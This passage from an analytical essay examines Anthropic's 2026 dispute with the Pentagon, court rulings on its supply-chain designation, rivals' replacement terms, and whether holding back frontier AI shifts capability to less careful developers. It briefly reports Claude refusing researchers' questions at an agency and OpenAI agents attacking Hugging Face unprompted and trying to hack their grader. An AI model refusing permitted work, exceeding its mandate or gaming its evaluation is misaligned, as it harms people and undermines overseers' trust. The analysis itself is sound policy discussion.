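The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law Lin considered concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person". The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm, because the way it trained its model might constrain military operations. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

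The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin described what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit also gave weight to evidence that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. Lin found only that an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that Amodei then told the Pentagon Anthropic had no objection.

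The judges also disagree about motive. The D.C. Circuit concluded that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Lin thought the refusal alone would not have led to such sweeping penalties. Hegseth's ultimatum is good evidence that Anthropic could have kept its Pentagon business, at least for the time being, by accepting the term. It doesn't explain why he tried to ban contractors from dealing with the company even on work unrelated to the military.

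The case was still open in late November 2026. Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, based on its record in three earlier cases. The Pentagon could meanwhile keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but Lin's ruling still blocked the wider measures. Civilian agencies could buy Claude for $1 per user through a government purchasing scheme until at least the end of October (FedScoop, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

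### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Replacing Claude took about seven months. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than a month after Hegseth's original deadline.

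People familiar with the work told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude a week earlier, for research, intelligence and military operations against Iran. They said Claude was embedded in Maven, where officials used it for tasks such as identifying possible targets. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's account, unless the recent use was outside Maven. Michael had reason to present the change as quick and easy, while some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have seen only part of the change. Either way, Claude was hard to replace. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are not "plug and play".

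The military still had AI during the delay because Anthropic kept supplying Claude until its rivals were ready. If the activity is military use of advanced AI in general, the replacement rate was therefore close to 1 throughout. Michael said Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Nobody has published an independent comparison.

But Anthropic had never objected to most of this work. If an analyst now summarises satellite images with ChatGPT instead of Claude, the change adds no harm of the kind Anthropic wanted to prevent, unless the new model makes more mistakes. Leakage depends on whether the Pentagon now uses AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The public record doesn't show that it has used any company's model for either, so a leakage rate can't be calculated.

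The Pentagon wanted the two limits removed from every contract, including Anthropic's. If Anthropic had accepted, the military could have immediately used Claude for any lawful purpose in systems where it was already installed. By refusing, Anthropic kept Claude from being used for the two restricted purposes but could not stop the Pentagon from seeking the same freedom from other companies. The refusal therefore failed to preserve the limits across the military, but it is unlikely to have made the terms weaker than acceptance would have.

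### Whether the new terms are weaker

OpenAI says its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier agreement on classified uses of AI, including Anthropic's. It published part of the text on 28 February, the day after announcing the deal, and added stronger language on surveillance in early March.

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's text as first published | OpenAI's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
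| General rule | Approved uses, with exceptions | All lawful purposes | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No unconstrained monitoring of private information, as existing law defines it | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not direct them independently where law or department policy requires human control | Unchanged |

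Critics say that "lawful" allows what Anthropic refused, and the published wording supports them on weapons. OpenAI's clause prohibits only what other rules already prohibit, whereas Anthropic's limit applied whether or not the law required human control. Pentagon policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The department can rewrite that policy, although OpenAI's clause refers to the version in force when OpenAI signed.

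The first version had a similar weakness on surveillance. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. A person would need weeks to piece together one individual's life from such records, whereas an AI system could do it for millions of people. The amendment deals with bought data directly, so it comes much closer to Anthropic's limit, but it covers only intentional surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

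OpenAI has a better case on enforcement. Anthropic's limits were only contractual. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to stop a forbidden use. OpenAI says that it runs its models in the cloud instead of handing them over, keeps control of its own safety systems and involves staff with security clearance. If these measures work as described, OpenAI could notice a violation that Anthropic would have missed. But they can enforce only the limits in the agreement, and outsiders can't check how they work on classified networks. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". Anthropic published an apology for the memo on 5 March but did not change its position on the two limits.

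OpenAI is only one of the replacements. xAI accepted "all lawful uses" without announcing comparable limits, and Google has signed a contract too. A department with several suppliers can give a sensitive task to the one with the fewest restrictions, so the strictest agreement offers little protection unless the others match it.

### The case for leaving lawful use to the government

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders, Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a software supplier should not add its own rules. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026) makes a practical version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical technology creates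 uncertainty for military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses.

This concern is strongest if the supplier has to interpret its rules during a crisis. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack would hardly have time to wait for an answer. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. Fixed limits in a contract are less of a problem because the military knows them beforehand and can buy another product for the forbidden uses.

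The Pentagon also argued that Claude might behave unpredictably. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges seemed persuaded by this at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But unpredictability is a reason to be careful with every model, including the ones that replaced Claude. It also supports Anthropic's argument that nobody should yet let such a system choose whom to kill.

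The claim that existing law is enough is weaker for surveillance than for ordinary military decisions. Legislators wrote many of the surveillance rules when following millions of people took far more staff than any agency had. Congress could close the gap with a law that, unlike one company's contract, would bind every supplier and agency. Until it does, a government that promises only to obey the law is promising less than most people probably assume. Anthropic's limits were a poor substitute for legislation, but that doesn't mean the company was wrong to insist on them.

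### What customers, employees and other suppliers learned

Anthropic's refusal had an effect even though OpenAI took its place. OpenAI strengthened its agreement within days, after critics compared it with the terms Anthropic had insisted on. Without a public refusal, OpenAI would have had less reason to publish its terms or improve them. If the amendment holds, the refusal made the replacement somewhat less harmful. Glover had this kind of side effect in mind when he argued that refusing a job can matter even if someone else takes it.

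Employees of the replacement companies OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic, filing a brief in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In 2018, staff pressure had helped push Google out of Project Maven. This time, employees' support for Anthropic did not stop either company from working with the Pentagon, though it may make them more careful about what they agree to next.

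More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic warned that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Yet when the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, it pointed to signs that Anthropic had gained customers by refusing the Pentagon's terms. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the order.

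The dispute didn't ruin Anthropic. The company listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors were mainly buying a fast-growing AI business, so the listing is little help in judging whether the refusal benefited the company financially. Like the drug makers that refused to supply drugs for executions, Anthropic earned most of its money from other customers. A smaller supplier that depended on military contracts might not have survived the same treatment.

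Other suppliers saw how much a refusal could hurt a company. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without warning or a hearing. Her ruling eased that fear, but the D.C. Circuit's decision revived some of it by letting the Pentagon exclude an American company that means no harm. The risk may lead suppliers to give up limits they would otherwise have asked for, or to object only in private.

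The government did not follow through on its threats consistently. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, other agencies were arranging to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cybersecurity. Trump met Amodei twice around the end of September and praised him publicly. A company whose product the government badly wants may therefore have more room to refuse than the events of February suggest.

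The Pentagon has been trying to reduce suppliers' room to refuse its terms. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, and that his first priority was to have several. Vincent reports that by the end of August both Grok and ChatGPT were available on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. With several models already installed and approved, the department would probably need much less than seven months to replace the next supplier that refuses a term.

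## Whether frontier AI capability moves to less careful developers when one holds back

The Pentagon could do without Claude because rivals had comparable models ready. The same competition affects a larger decision for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. If one holds back because it thinks its next model would be too dangerous, a less careful company may build a similar model anyway. Anthropic cited this risk when it dropped a pledge to pause in February 2026, but it still delayed its next model in November.

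### The case for staying at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he was already working on AI's risks in 2016 and wondered whether he should be in the field at all. He decided that the size of the risk depends on how developers build, test and guard their models, so a careful company could do good by building AI itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that staying out either deprives people of AI's benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

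Amodei goes further than the claim that someone else would build frontier AI anyway. He argues that Anthropic can also make its rivals safer, through what he calls a "race to the top", so that AI poses less risk than if the company did not exist. Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its reputation helps it recruit. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

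There is some evidence of such influence. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Eleven others have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's post for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. But a company can adopt a similar framework without becoming as careful as Anthropic.

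Critics reply that each careful entrant also speeds up the race. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the leading company has the most influence on the others but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, prompts others to pursue it too. Amodei also says that a company can influence its rivals without leading, though less strongly.

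Suppose that five developers each impose 10 units of risk, 50 in total, and that a careful sixth would add 4. Its entry reduces total risk only if the others follow its example and cut their combined risk by more than 4 units, or 8%. If its entry also makes the others hurry, so that each imposes 11 units, they have to cut their combined 55 units by more than 9, or about 16%. Both effects are very hard to measure, so the spread of safety frameworks doesn't show whether Anthropic has reduced total risk.

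Anthropic also has an interest in making this argument, because it gives the company a reason to build and sell frontier models. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

### The pledge to pause

In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development and release of more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. Williams and Freund point to an exception in the first version that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

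Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Anthropic argues in it that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic changed its policy because it predicted leakage, not because a pause had caused any.

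Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove it was high either. These ambiguous results made a weak case for other companies and governments to act. Some safeguards it might need were also beyond any single company. The research institute RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

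Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It also still promised to delay development in two situations, both of which concern models that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses if it loses its lead.
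- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic had in mind when it revised the policy. These terms are from version 3.0, and Anthropic had issued three more versions by late May.

If Anthropic argues that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, the revised policy also requires it to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve the risk report. But Anthropic writes the comparison itself, and the policy requires outside review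 only in limited circumstances.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. They still worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They add that if the problem is collective, then by its own logic Anthropic must push harder for regulation.

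In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. If rivals copied Anthropic's framework because of its example, they may copy its retreat too.

### Which gains by rivals count as leakage

Suppose a careful developer would reach a dangerous capability in month 6 and a less careful rival in month 10. The careful developer decides to wait until month 14. The table shows three ways the rival might then progress.

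| What happens to the rival | When it reaches the capability | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| It carries on as planned | Month 10 | None |
| It gains staff, customers or chips because the careful developer waits | Month 8 | Two extra months of risk |
| It can no longer copy the careful developer's model | Month 13 | Negative: three fewer months of risk |

If the rival carries on as planned, the harm it does isn't leakage, because it would have had the capability in month 10 anyway. The delay still prevents whatever harm the careful developer's own model would have done between months 6 and 14. People may nevertheless blame the delay, because they will see a careless company overtake a careful one.

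The careful developer loses its lead in all three cases. This costs it money, but it increases harm only if the developer was using its lead to reduce risk, for example by finding weaknesses before a less careful company built something similar. Anthropic makes this argument about safety research, and the argument's strength depends on how much of that research requires being at the frontier.

If one developer refuses a user's request, the user can take it to a rival's laxer model, so leakage can also happen even if the rival's progress doesn't change.

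### How far behind the followers are

Most published estimates compare the United States with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, so ChinaTalk adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually a few months or less apart and usually lead Chinese developers by no more than 6–12 months.

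If these figures are right, an American company that holds back alone can delay a capability's first appearance by a few months at most. This is why developers find the replacement argument so persuasive.

An open-weight AI model is easier to take over than an oil field. Once a developer releases one, anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, copying it costs almost nothing, and nobody can recall it. The replacement rate can then be far above 1, as with a published method. Training a new frontier model is harder than taking over an oil field, because it requires a great deal of money and huge numbers of scarce chips, which few companies can get.

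The think tank IFP estimates, according to ChinaTalk, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. Based on past progress, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. There is little evidence for this figure. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain more than that in total, since they can also adopt methods that American companies have already proven and buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

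Giving up computing power would shrink the United States' lead less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. Suppose that a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead before distillation, and that every doubling contributes equally. Each of the four doublings is then worth 3.25 months. If American developers used half as much computing power, they would lose one doubling and keep a lead of 9.75 months. If Chinese developers recovered half of that through distillation, about 5 months would remain. If they still recovered 6.5 months, half of the original lead, about 3 months would remain.

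American developers could also keep training at the same speed but release their models later. ChinaTalk argues that if American developers held models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would get new models to learn from about six months later, so the gap might stay the same or widen. That would be negative leakage, as in the last row of the table.

This argument applies to American developers as a group. If only one of them delays a release, Chinese developers can learn from the others' models, which are at most a few months behind. A delay would also slow followers less if American companies stopped distillation by other means. Followers that could no longer copy would fall behind anyway, and delaying a release would not slow them further. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its countermeasures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers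 to find ways around them.

### Anthropic's delays in 2026

Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The lead would have shrunk even if rivals had kept to their own schedules, so this doesn't show that they sped up because Anthropic waited. The restraint was also partial, since American agencies were already arranging to use Mythos in April.

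Later in the year, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks and longer if necessary.

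In February Anthropic argued that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, but by November it was doing so itself with a delay. These positions are compatible if six weeks is too short for a careless rival to take over. In that case, though, a company can do more on its own than one might conclude from the February revision.

So far there is little sign that the delay has sent staff or customers to rivals. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has reassigned dozens of engineers within the company, from improving its models' capabilities to security, safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Customers had little reason to leave, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement,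 but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

It is too early to know what rivals will gain. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. We can't infer from that proposal whether OpenAI will use the six weeks to get ahead. The next generation of models may show who is in front, but it will be hard to distinguish a rival that sped up from one that kept to its plans. Anthropic has also continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the lost time.

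Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had put off pretraining for more than a month and that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. But it objects that the company first disclosed the delay as a business risk and then, after listing its shares, presented it as leadership on safety.

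Anthropic has also adopted an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

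If Anthropic trained three such models a year, the waits would total six weeks, and a rival that didn't wait could gain up to that much time every year. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Among American companies, that would largely remove the disadvantage of being careful.

### Users who turn to another model

Developers publish reports about people they ban for trying to misuse their models. These reports are evidence that people attempt misuse, but they don't measure how often a ban prevents it, because a company generally can't see what a banned user does on another company's service.

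How much a refusal achieves depends on which other models the user can turn to. If every model of similar ability also refuses, the user has to use a weaker one. Suppose a developer refuses 100 harmful users, 60 of them switch to an older model, and each does half as much harm as they would have done with the newest model. The leakage rate is then 30%.

That rate can rise as the alternatives improve. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, and users can strip the safeguards from a model that runs on their own computers. If such models trail the frontier by about seven months, a refusal keeps the newest abilities from a determined user for about that long. A less determined user may give up, as some occasional smokers smoked less when CVS stopped selling cigarettes. Even a few months' delay can help if software companies or health authorities use it to prepare.

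This may justify Anthropic's decision to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what others do. Anthropic says it could put them in place at reasonable cost, and blocking requests for help with such weapons doesn't require it to stop training new models.

If ordinary customers switch to a rival, their spending could help it build its next model. ChinaTalk expects American developers to lose some revenue if they slow down, but doubts that it would necessarily go to Chinese ones.

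### Proposals to slow down together

In his September essay, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

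Joint action is more likely to work here than in many industries because so few companies can train frontier models. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. In the bank example, other lenders replaced very little of the lost lending once most of the market had withdrawn.

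Amodei proposed starting with embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's and check whether it keeps its promises. They could confirm a delay that outsiders can't see. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. But thezvi reports that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

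The next step would be for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call to slow down. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That might reduce copying, but companies would still use their most capable models internally. Anthropic's policy treats systems that AI companies use extensively as the most likely source of sabotage in the near term.

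By November Amodei was arguing that only a law could ensure that companies complied widely. He proposed requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the waiting period and a slower pace overall. His proposal would also let a regulator block the release of a model that was too dangerous.

An American law would bind Anthropic's American rivals but not its Chinese ones, much as a carbon price in one region leaves foreign factories free to expand. Amodei would address this by continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which would limit how much of the work Chinese developers could take over. Harstad's coalition similarly buys coal deposits to keep others from mining them.

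Amodei's last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify their compliance. The United States has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which he welcomed. A hotline may help contain an accident, but it doesn't slow AI development.

Neither government has shown much interest in going further. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Beijing has some reason to read it that way, since Amodei combines his offer of cooperation with export controls. Trump's objection holds only if the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that a moderate slowdown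 by all American developers would shrink the lead without ending it, but the estimates depend on uncertain figures for how much Chinese developers gain by copying.

An agreement that included China would also test how much the argument for building frontier AI depends on the fear of less careful rivals. Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a complete pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, powerful AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns leakage, and it would no longer apply if every country stopped. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would not, his opposition does not depend on the danger from less careful developers.
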